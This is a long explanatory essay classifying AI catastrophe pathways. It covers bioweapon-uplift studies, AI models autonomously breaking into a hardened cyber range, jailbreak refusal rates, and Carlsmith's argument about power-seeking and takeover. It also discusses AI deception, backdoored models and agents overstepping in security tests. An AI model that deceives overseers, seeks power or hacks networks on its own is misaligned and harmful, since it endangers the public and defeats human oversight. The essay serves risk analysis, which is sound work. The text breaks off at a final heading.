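# Designed capabilities and unintended side effects in AI catastrophe scenarios

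## What separates a designed capability from an unintended side effect?

People can use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to do damage, or they can cause damage as a by-product of using them for something else. Research on catastrophic risk from AI covers both. Some of it starts from what a system can do, such as help an amateur make a pathogen or break into a power company's network. Other work starts from what happens when companies, governments and households use AI for ordinary purposes, without trying to hurt anyone. Thousands of firms might come to rely on the same flawed model, or people might hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back.

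A designed capability is something an AI system can do on purpose, for its user or for a goal of its own, that could cause mass harm. It counts as designed even if the developers did not want it. For example, a company that trains a model to find and fix software bugs also gets one that can find bugs to exploit. An unintended side effect is a harmful result of building or using AI that the people involved did not aim for, whether or not they could foresee it.

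A catastrophe here is harm on the scale of about a million deaths, or comparable damage to society. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sets the threshold at several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, refers to "severe harm" to humanity without giving a number. Large harm can also be diffuse, meaning it is spread over many people or events, each too small to count as a catastrophe alone. In a correlated failure, many systems fail together because they share a model, a supplier or a flaw.

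Developers look for designed capabilities with dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would help cause mass harm. As Shah and colleagues describe the method, the developer writes tasks that stand in for the feared misuse, sets a threshold score, and adds safeguards if the model reaches it. A safety framework is a developer's published set of such rules, stating which risks it tests for and what it does at each threshold. Some side effects appear only once people are using a system. Finding them requires post-deployment monitoring, which is the collection and analysis of evidence on a system's effects after release.

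An unintended side effect of AI resembles a side channel in computer security, which is a leak through a by-product of computation, such as the time it takes or the power it draws. Suppose a program checks a password letter by letter and stops at the first wrong one. It never displays the password, and its login function passes every test. But a guess with the right first letter takes slightly longer to fail, so anyone who can time the responses precisely enough can work out the password one letter at a time. In both cases, the harm arises outside the function that people test. Unlike a side channel, which does damage only when an attacker exploits it, a side effect can do damage without an attacker.

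### Accidents, misuse and structure

By 2019, people commonly divided AI risks into accidents and misuse. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argues that this division misses a great deal. It uses "accident" for harm from an AI system that behaves in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. It uses "misuse" for harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, but also extends the term to unethical use in general, with malice as the clearest case. Both terms direct attention to the last step before the harm, where someone can fix a system or punish a person.

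Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the European railways before the First World War to illustrate structural risk, which in AI arises from how the technology changes incentives and relations among many actors, with no single culprit or broken part. On one reading of the war's origins, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and this helped turn a crisis into a war that many of them entered for defensive reasons. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but if this reading is right, the trains ran as planned and nobody misused them. As a rough test, a risk is structural if a change in one person's behaviour would not have made much difference. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that with an avalanche, it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

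Incentives can also contribute to harm that looks like a plain malfunction. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, treats structure as a perspective that one can take on any risk, so the crash can be both an accident and a structural failure. The post concludes that it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural unless one first defines a category with clear boundaries, which is a problem for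 anyone who counts risks by type.

### Whose intention?

"Unintended" means little unless it is clear whose intention counts. There are at least four candidates: the developer, the user, the AI system, and society.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a system's intended purpose is whatever its "provider", the organisation that puts it on the market, presents it as being for. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which sorts some 9,000 AI incidents, follows the Act. It counts any use that departs from the provider's purpose as misuse, even if the system worked as designed, and treats harm from a system's own errors or bias in ordinary use as within purpose. It also warns that public incident databases often enter the misuser's aim as the system's purpose. A fraud committed with a voice generator can therefore have "fraud" as the purpose in one record and "speech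 synthesis" in another.

Shah and colleagues sort risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent. In misuse, the user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. In a mistake, the system does not know that its outputs will cause harm. In their example, an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line without knowing that the line needs maintenance. The fourth group is structural risks. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the groups overlap. The groups also leave gaps. For example, misuse and misalignment both require harm against the developer's intent, so harm that the developer wants fits neither. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI models, considers the builder's intentions as well as the users', and gives the example of PoisonGPT,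 a model made to spread misinformation.

Shah and colleagues use a very broad sense of "know" when they discuss whether an AI system knows that it is causing harm. A system knows the reason for a harmful output if it could in principle predict that reason from something within itself or its training, even if it could never put the reason into words. A chatbot that jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral has therefore made a mistake, while a loan model that marks down applicants from minority groups is misaligned because the bias is in the model.

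That breadth matters for the line between capabilities and side effects. Misalignment in the general sense, an AI system pursuing goals or showing behaviour that its developers and users did not want, falls on both sides of it. A system that deceives its supervisors in order to reach a goal is exercising a designed capability. The biased loan model is not trying to do anything to anyone, and the harm it causes is a side effect. (Some would say that even a takeover by a scheming AI is a side effect of building it, since no human wanted it.)

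Society is the most difficult of the four because it has no single set of intentions. Critch and Russell (2023) point out in *TASRA* that when several AI systems built for different purposes contribute to one harm, there may be no well-defined creator's intent to compare the outcome with. At most, we can compare it with what laws and collective decisions are meant to achieve.

### Unintended is not the same as unforeseen

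The American sociologist Robert K. Merton published the classic analysis of this subject, "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", in 1936. He asked why deliberate action so often has results that the actor did not expect. Ignorance and error are the obvious reasons. Merton added the "imperious immediacy of interest", which means that people can want the immediate result so much that they do not consider what else will follow. Basic values can have the same effect when people feel bound to act whatever the consequences. A public prediction can defeat itself by changing the behaviour it describes. Merton also warned against assuming that unforeseen consequences are always unwelcome.

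Merton's article was about consequences that people fail to anticipate. Merton and other writers later used "unintended" as if it meant the same as "unanticipated", but people can anticipate an effect without intending it. China's one-child policy led to a shortage of girls because many families preferred sons. Nobody in government wanted the shortage, but the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh found that officials had foreseen it, went ahead anyway, and kept the matter out of public debate. More foresight would have changed nothing, so the question is why the officials accepted the shortage. AI research still conflates the two ideas. *The AI risk repository* (2024), for example, codes a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal and unintentional if it is an unexpected one. *Unintended by Design* argues that people use the phrase "unintended consequences" to dismiss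 ethical and political concerns about technology.

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), objected on similar grounds. He expects reckless and negligent deployment by people who are mostly just somewhat selfish, and who will put everybody at some risk for a large benefit to themselves. Calling this an "accident", he argues, makes it sound unpredictable and excuses the people responsible. In the discussion below his post he wrote, "A known side-effect is not an accident." He also objects to "misuse" because it makes the deployment sound like a supervillain's plan.

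Several researchers disagreed. John Wentworth replied that industrial accidents usually come from painfully obvious risks that nobody mitigated. Steven Byrnes noted that people often get blamed for accidents, as they were by the commission on the Three Mile Island accident. He also wanted a word for the case where an AI kills everyone even though the people who switched it on did not want that, because newcomers tend to assume that the danger must come from someone who does. Rohin Shah argued that "structural" is the term that suggests no one in particular did wrong, whereas people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents. Rob Bensinger thought the terms were poor but the concepts were natural, since the developers either intended the bad outcome or did not.

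Krueger's question back to Bensinger looks like the crux. Does "intended" mean that the developers sought the outcome, or only that it was a predictable result of what they did? The replies seem right about everyday usage, and plenty of engineers use "accident" without excusing anybody. But the replies don't resolve Krueger's complaint about the two-way split, which he later called his main objection. The split has no obvious place for a harm that developers foresee, do not want and tolerate. Adding misalignment as a third class does not help much. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has all three classes, but it reserves "accident" for harm that occurs without anyone realising the consequences, so it too leaves out harm that is foreseen and tolerated.

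Criminal law makes finer distinctions, which a commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* set out. The most serious category is intent, followed by oblique intent, where the person knows that the side effect will follow. Recklessness means knowing that it might, and negligence means not knowing when one should have. It is an accident only if nobody could expect the person to know. A side effect can fall into any of these categories except the first.

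Critch and Russell make the same distinction in a decision tree for society-scale harm. They ask in turn whether a unified group is accountable for creating the technology, whether its creators expected a major impact, whether they expected a substantial risk, and whether they meant to harm anyone. Creators who expected the risk but did not want the harm fall under "willful indifference", and pollution is one of the examples.

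### Chin's seven dimensions

Intention is one of seven dimensions along which Chin compares catastrophic risks.

| Dimension | What varies |
|---|---|
| Intent | Whether anyone meant the harm |
| Competency | Whether the AI succeeds at something unwanted or fails at something wanted |
| Entity | Whether the danger comes from humans, AI or a combination |
| Polarity | Whether one agent causes the harm or several do through their interactions |
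| Linearity | Whether cause leads to effect directly or through feedback loops and cascades |
| Reach | Whether the harm stays with those involved in the activity or spills over to outsiders |
| Order | Whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier effect |

The competency row is included because people often confuse side effects with malfunctions. A system can do exactly what its makers built it to do and still have terrible side effects, as may have happened with the railways.

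Chin scores six risks this way. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are rated intentional, competent, single-agent, linear and first-order, as are cyberattacks. Sudden loss of control to an AI is rated "variable" on intent. Gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict are all rated unintentional, and each also differs from the weapons cases on other dimensions. The pattern is suggestive, but Chin chose these last three risks partly because they combined the dimensions in distinct ways, so some of the contrast comes from the selection. Individual scores are also debatable. For example, Chin rates the reach of biological weapons as "internalized", though most victims of a released pathogen would have had no part in making it.

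Chin also objects to the term "threat modelling", which in cybersecurity means analysing how an attacker might get in. The term suggests that there is a threat actor, and some AI risks have none. He prefers "risk pathway modeling", while other writers use "threat modelling" and "risk modelling" interchangeably. In the broad sense, a threat model is a step-by-step account of how a particular source of danger leads to harm, whether or not there is a threat actor.

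### One market crash, four holders of intention

In a hypothetical case, a company sells an AI trading agent to pension funds. One morning prices slip, the agent at one large fund sells fast, programs elsewhere sell in response, and the market loses half its value and does not recover. The damage to society is great enough to count as a catastrophe. A milder version happened in the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when interacting trading algorithms wiped roughly a trillion dollars off US shares within minutes, before prices rebounded. Critch and Russell classify that event under diffusion of responsibility, while Chin uses it as a precedent for gradual loss of control.

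Suppose first that the developer had bet on falling prices, wanted the crash, and built the agent to start a panic. Critch and Russell would call this criminal weaponization. It is clearly a designed capability, although neither Shah and colleagues' definition of misuse nor their definition of misalignment covers it.

In other cases the developer is honest but the user is not, as when a fund manager who has privately bet against the market tells the agent to trigger a sell-off. This is misuse, and the harm again comes from a designed capability, even though the developer never wanted the agent to have that capability. For the developer, the crash is an unwanted result of selling a useful product.

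In a third version, both humans are honest. Training rewarded the agent for profit, and the agent has learned that it can make money by frightening other traders into selling. It starts the panic as a means to its goal, so this is misalignment but still a designed capability. If the agent had sold its shares without planning for anyone else's reaction, the panic would have been a side effect.

The remaining case involves society as a whole. Hundreds of funds run copies of the same agent, and each copy follows a sensible instruction to sell when losses pass a limit. Legislators allowed automated trading because it makes buying and selling cheaper, and no law or public body was meant to cause a crash. If the copies all sell at once and the market crashes, the risk is classed as structural, the event is a correlated failure, and the harm is a side effect. What the developer knew affects the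 blame, but the harm is a side effect either way. If the developer's own simulations had shown that the copies might all sell at once, releasing the agent was reckless. If the developer should have run such a simulation and didn't, that was negligent. Testing a single copy would have shown only that it follows its instructions and trades sensibly.

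## How do designed capabilities lead to catastrophe?

In accounts of catastrophe that start from a designed capability, a person or an AI system wants something that involves mass harm, and AI makes some of the steps toward it easier. All the steps have to succeed. If a plot has five steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the plot succeeds about 3% of the time. If AI makes two of those steps certain, the chance rises to 12.5%, and if ten times as many people can then attempt it, the expected number of successes is forty times what it was. But a single step that AI does not help with can still prevent the plot from succeeding.

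One reason to worry more about this kind of harm than about accidents is that someone is trying to cause it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, draws a contrast with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. An attacker can choose the target where the damage will be worst and, if one attempt fails, look for another way in.

### Biological weapons

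*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) divides a biological plot into choosing an agent and a target, obtaining materials, producing the agent, turning it into a weapon and releasing it, while staying safe and getting past defences. ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) To kill a million people, the disease would probably also have to spread from person to person faster than health authorities could contain it. Contagion makes this pathway very worrying, because the attacker has to cause only the first infections.

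AI can help with the steps that depend on knowledge by explaining, planning and troubleshooting, but a chatbot cannot obtain materials or do lab work. It helps a lot with tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) gave novices up to 13 hours to work on problems relevant to biosecurity. Novices with large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) found that every AI agent tested outperformed the median expert on all three tasks, which combine biology with programming.

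Results in a real laboratory were different. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman et al. (2026) gave 153 people with minimal lab experience eight weeks in a working lab in summer 2025 to attempt tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use leading AI models with the safety filters off, and the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

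So few people finished that the trial could not have detected a modest effect. When Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made no difference, and a threefold gain looks unlikely. But people with AI tended to get further before they failed.

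Some readers took the trial as evidence that lab work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain only through practice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and lab notebooks for a task in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA and then join them. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having requested the right pieces. But many of them had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. The other 27 might have failed at the bench even with the right pieces and method, but the models' bad advice clearly held some of them back, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. That makes the trial less reassuring, because developers can fix a model's errors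 more easily than a novice can gain years of practice.

Newer studies of people have mostly tested planning rather than hands-on work. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, had non-experts write attack plans with and without AI. Specialists then rated the plans without knowing which had used AI. The plans with AI help sometimes earned ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons, which harm people with radiation but without a nuclear explosion. The scenarios aimed at 100 or more casualties, so a successful attack could still fall far short of a catastrophe. In November 2026 the developer Reflection compared its model with a rival, Kimi K3, as an aid to novices planning a biological attack. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), that trial was small, involved no lab work and produced no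 statistically significant result, but Reflection is running laboratory trials for more capable models.

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that inexperience in the lab provides little protection against misuse, because the simplest path takes only basic lab skills. Automation could weaken this protection further. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments. People still had to build the lab, prepare the supplies and deal with some equipment failures, and Turner sees no evidence that a novice could do dangerous work with it.

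Most of these studies also test novices, who start from a very low chance of success. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Someone who can already do the lab work but lacks one piece of theory might gain more from a chatbot than any undergraduate in the 2025 trial did.

### Cyberattack

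A catastrophic cyberattack would also require many steps to succeed. The attackers would have to choose a target whose failure would hurt many people, break in, gain control and stay hidden long enough to act. They would then need to know how to turn control of computers into physical or economic damage, and that damage would have to last despite efforts to repair it. An hour-long power cut kills few people, whereas a million deaths would probably require something like the loss of electricity and clean water across a large region for weeks.

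The best evidence about breaking in and gaining control comes from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack. Its hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI planted a weak route in earlier ranges for models to find, but not in Zero Energy. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, helped review Zero Energy's security.

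AISI ran three OpenAI models on its cyber range. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the times and costs, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the number of runs.

| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
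| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range and had expected it to last much longer. The models received only an objective. They formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. As recently as April, it was news that a model could finish a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

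The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The network had automated protection but no security team watching for or responding to intruders, so the results don't show whether a model could stay hidden or do real damage on a live network. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold, although they had no login details. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and Zorz notes that better supporting software, larger budgets or a human guide could improve them.

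Safeguards reduce but don't eliminate the danger from the public version. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A determined attacker can make many attempts, so a failure rate of about one in twelve is still a problem. Real targets have also proved harder than simulated ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in tests on real software and hardware, Astra's success rate on hard challenges was 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier.

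Real-world attacks are starting to reflect these capabilities. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that in early November 2026, experts had yet to see a rise in attacks to match the flood of newly discovered software flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but said that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). For now, AI is mainly making familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more numerous. That could still contribute to a catastrophe, because hitting many targets at once would stretch the people who do the repairs. Defenders have AI too, but Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that they cannot yet use it as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more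 than defenders*).

None of these results tests the last step, from controlling a network to causing mass deaths. But breaking into a network used to require a skilled team, and Zero Energy suggests that this requirement is weakening fast.

### Loss of control

In the third pathway, the AI system is the attacker. Carlsmith's argument concerns systems with three traits: they have advanced capabilities in fields that bring power, such as science, strategy or hacking; they make and carry out plans; and they understand what they would gain from having power over people. Such a system has a reason to seek power, because money, computers and influence are useful for almost any goal. It might, for example, pay people to work for it, deceive them into doing so, or coordinate with copies of itself.

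Carlsmith breaks the worry into six premises about the period up to 2070. He gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability, given those above | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
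| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The total is the product of the six numbers:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … = 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Multiplying the probabilities does not require the premises to be independent, because each probability already takes the earlier premises into account. In practice, it is hard to estimate probabilities this way. Carlsmith warns that people may fail to imagine how much they would change their minds if the earlier premises came true. People may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case a longer list produces a lower product. Using few premises can make the product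 too high by hiding how many things must happen. The product also leaves out power-seeking catastrophes in which one of the premises is false.

Carlsmith's estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for the premises, and by May 2022 he had raised it above 10%. The first two premises seem much more likely to be true now than they did in 2021. Hacking is one of his examples of an advanced capability, and companies are already selling agents that plan and act. Setting both premises to 100% and leaving the others unchanged would raise his 2021 estimate to almost 10%.

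Premises 3 to 5 are harder to test because they depend on what systems would want and how people would respond. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps the argument onto narrower claims, such as whether a system knows that it is an AI and knows whether it is in training or in use. There is some evidence that agents overstep: in the summer of 2026, models from four developers reached real computer systems during security tests, mostly by basic means. But overstepping in a test is very different from seeking power over humanity, and Carlsmith does not think that a system which tried would necessarily succeed. Early failures might alarm people enough to recall products, pass laws or agree on international limits. He gives his fifth premise only 40%, partly because people might still regain control after a trillion dollars of damage.

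### Is a takeover a side effect?

Takeover is a designed capability because seizing power takes planning, and probably deception and hacking, all of which the system would do on purpose. The deaths are harder to classify. Carlsmith points out that a system that doesn't hate people might still kill them as a means to its goal, if they threaten its plans or compete with it for resources. But his list of ways people could lose out also includes "sufficient indifference" to the things they need to survive, such as food, water and a habitable climate. If a system took most of the world's farmland and electricity to run more computers and a famine followed, the famine would be a by-product, because it would do nothing to advance the system's goal.

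The developers set out to build a useful agent. The takeover is a side effect they did not intend, whether the system killed people deliberately or starved them through indifference.

The same event can therefore appear under either heading, and moving it from one to the other would change any comparison of the two kinds of risk. For testing, classifying a takeover by its means makes more sense, because an evaluation for hacking or deception could detect part of the ability to take over, however the deaths would occur. Carlsmith's estimate does not cover misaligned systems that cause a catastrophe without seeking power, and those cases fit much better under side effects.

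### Ngo's case for merging misuse and misalignment

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on his research at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) While AI is a tool, it is fairly easy to tell whether a person is using it to do harm or the system is doing harm of its own accord. Once AI systems are agents, misusing one mostly means telling it to do something by itself. After that, the system might do exactly what it would have done if it had chosen the goal itself. In the Zero Energy test, for example, the models worked without human help once they had their objective, and the owner of a real network would face much the same intrusion whoever had chosen that objective.

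Ngo argues that the technical work also overlaps. Developers need similar tools to monitor AI systems for bad behaviour and users for abuse. A model that behaves well until it identifies an opportunity to misbehave is hard to detect for the same reason as a model with a backdoor (hidden behaviour that someone has planted and can trigger later).

Ngo thinks the identity of the actors matters more for policy. People who worry about terrorists making bioweapons tend to want AI models kept out of public hands. But Ngo thinks military programmes have probably built most of the worst bioweapons, and states will have advanced AI in any case, so openly available models might do more to help defend against them. He suggests thinking instead about a "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately. Outsiders often don't need to know whether the humans or the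 AIs are in charge of it.

He is persuasive about what happens after the first instruction, but the source of that instruction still matters for prevention. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers high-risk, which can stop a malicious customer but not a model that came up with the plan itself. Some misuse also falls outside his category, since a person who releases a pathogen out of hatred may have no interest in power. A coalition also has to be attempting something, and the pension funds' identical trading agents were not.

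## How could AI cause a catastrophe that nobody aimed at?

The pension funds' trading agents crashed a market without planning to. In an accident like that, no attacker picks the worst target or tries again after a failure, so something else has to make the harm large and keep people from stopping it. Writers on AI risk have described four ways this could happen. The people who deploy AI may gain while others suffer the harm. Many institutions may rely on one system and fail together. AI may pursue a measurable goal at the expense of what people want. Finally, companies and governments may stop needing human workers and so lose much of their reason to look after people.

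### Costs that fall on other people

Suppose that ten firms can each deploy an AI system that earns the firm 2 (in billions of dollars, say) and does 10 of damage, which the ten firms bear equally. A firm that deploys pays only 1 of that 10 itself, so it comes out 1 ahead whatever the others do. All ten deploy, and each ends up with

2 − (10 × 10) / 10 = −8

If none had deployed, each would have ended up with 0. The firms may all foresee this, but one that holds back alone does even worse, because it earns nothing and still bears 9 of damage from its rivals.

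Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, applies similar reasoning to accidents. Companies might replace people with an AI system that makes more errors because it is cheaper and somebody else pays for some of the accidents. Bales adds that even a system that makes fewer errors than people could do more harm in total if each failure brings down a whole network instead of one component, causing, for example, blackouts or hospital shutdowns.

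One objection is that people often solve problems like this. Each of the ten firms would be 8 better off under a ban, so they have good reason to agree to one. A law that made each firm pay for all the damage it caused would also work, since deploying would then cost a firm 8 instead of earning it 1.

This reply is convincing when the firms harm each other, but less so when they harm the public. Then each firm keeps its 2, the public loses 100, and the firms have a reason to lobby against the ban. Liability also works badly for rare disasters. If the damage of 10 is really a 1% chance of damage of 1,000, a firm worth 50 can't pay for the disaster. It can lose at most 50, or 0.5 on average, so deploying still looks profitable.

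Firms might keep doing something that they know could kill a million people because others would share the harm, but that incentive doesn't make the technology capable of killing that many.

### One flaw in many places

Suppose that ten hospitals each run an AI system that has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is

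0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

which is so small that nobody needs to plan for it. If all ten hospitals use the same model and a flaw in that model is the only cause of failure, the chance is 1%, or three to four days a year. Each hospital is exactly as reliable as before, so an inspector who checked them one at a time would see no difference. Even a small overlap matters a great deal. If the shared flaw causes only a tenth of each hospital's failures, all ten still fail together about 0.1% of the time, which is 10¹⁷ times as often as in the independent case.

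In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the sociologist Charles Perrow explained how such failures spread. He focused on systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity here means that parts can affect each other in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot see. Tight coupling means that steps follow each other so quickly, and with so little slack, that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will sometimes have a serious accident even if everyone does their job. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add more parts that can interact. AI agents could make systems more complex and more tightly coupled, since their inner workings are hard to inspect and they act faster than people can check.

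Other researchers pointed out that some organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, run complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents. This suggests that Perrow was too pessimistic about what training and a good safety culture can do. But those organisations learned from long experience with systems that changed slowly, while companies replace AI models every few months.

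Algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers use the same algorithm, can do harm even if the algorithm never breaks down. In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled employers ranking job applicants and showed that employers can make worse hires overall when they all use one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what each would have used alone. When employers judge separately, an applicant whom one of them underrates gets another chance with the next.

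Similar AI agents also tend to make the same choice when they would do better to spread out. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave groups of 50 GPT agents a routing tip and added one sentence warning that others might follow it. With the warning, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 minutes to 95, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Two other model families shifted in the same direction but did not get stuck on one road. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents took 80 minutes on average and the people took 44.

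*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) found something similar in a task where agents had nine jobs to send to two places, one with room for six jobs and the other with room for two. In all 24 runs where the agents shared a record of an earlier success, every agent chose the larger place, so they finished six jobs when eight were possible. A calculation that assumed the agents chose independently, but with the same tendencies, accounted for the average loss, so they did not need to copy each other for this to happen.

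A shared model can make failures less frequent. If each system has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, ten hospitals with independent systems have a 9.6% chance of at least one failure, compared with 1% if they all share one system. The developer can also fix a flaw in the shared system everywhere at once. Sharing may therefore be better when the possible harm is small. It is much less attractive when the possible harm is very large, because all ten hospitals fail together, leaving none to take in patients as the other nine could if only one failed.

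Even if many AI systems failed together, essential services would have to stay down for weeks to cause a million deaths, as with a cyberattack. That is less likely if people can go back to older methods. If hospitals have dismissed the staff who could work without the AI system, an outage that would once have been a nuisance could last much longer.

### Targets that stand in for what people want

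In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano rejected the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. He described two failures he considered more realistic. One involves AI systems that seek influence, and is closer to the takeover scenarios Carlsmith analysed. The other, which he called "going out with a whimper", could happen without any AI system seeking power.

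Machine learning tries many things and keeps whatever scores well, so it needs a goal that can be measured. Clicks, profits and reported crimes are easy to count, but it is much harder to measure whether readers understand the world better, whether a company does any good, or whether people are safe. Christiano expected AI to make people far better at getting what they can measure, while their ability to get what they can't measure lagged behind. At first, improving the measure also improves what people care about, and everyone is pleased. Later, the measure keeps improving but the real outcome does not. For example, a system might lower reported crime by discouraging people from reporting it. Someone then adds a new measure to correct the problem, and the system learns to satisfy that one too.

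This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several versions. In one, a relationship that holds in ordinary conditions breaks down at extremes. For example, suppose a news app pushes stories at its readers with strength *x*. The time they spend reading is 10*x*, and the benefit to them is 10*x* − *x*².

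| Strength of the push | Time spent reading | Benefit to readers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 5 | 50 | 25 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 15 | 150 | −75 |

As long as the app can't push harder than 5, reading time is an excellent guide to what helps readers. The same target becomes harmful with a stronger system, even as the company's figures keep improving.

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* doubts that this is likely enough to be worth worrying about. It reads the argument as relying heavily on the assumption that the gap between goals that are easy and hard to measure is much larger for machine learning than for people and their institutions. Companies and governments already pursue bad proxies, and the world has survived. Bales concedes that proxies such as gross domestic product (GDP) already drive many decisions, but he thinks AI could make matters worse because it may concentrate power,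 remove human preferences from decisions and act on a larger scale. Nobody has lived in a society run by AI, so people should be less confident that its failures will be mild.

A stronger objection is that people can change a bad target, and a measure that was killing large numbers of people would be hard to miss. So the argument needs a reason why people would fail to correct it. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that people could eventually lose the ability to reverse changes, because almost all the actors in the world would be AI systems that did not want them reversed. That could turn a bad target into a catastrophe, but it assumes that people have already handed over most of their power.

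### When companies and governments stop needing people

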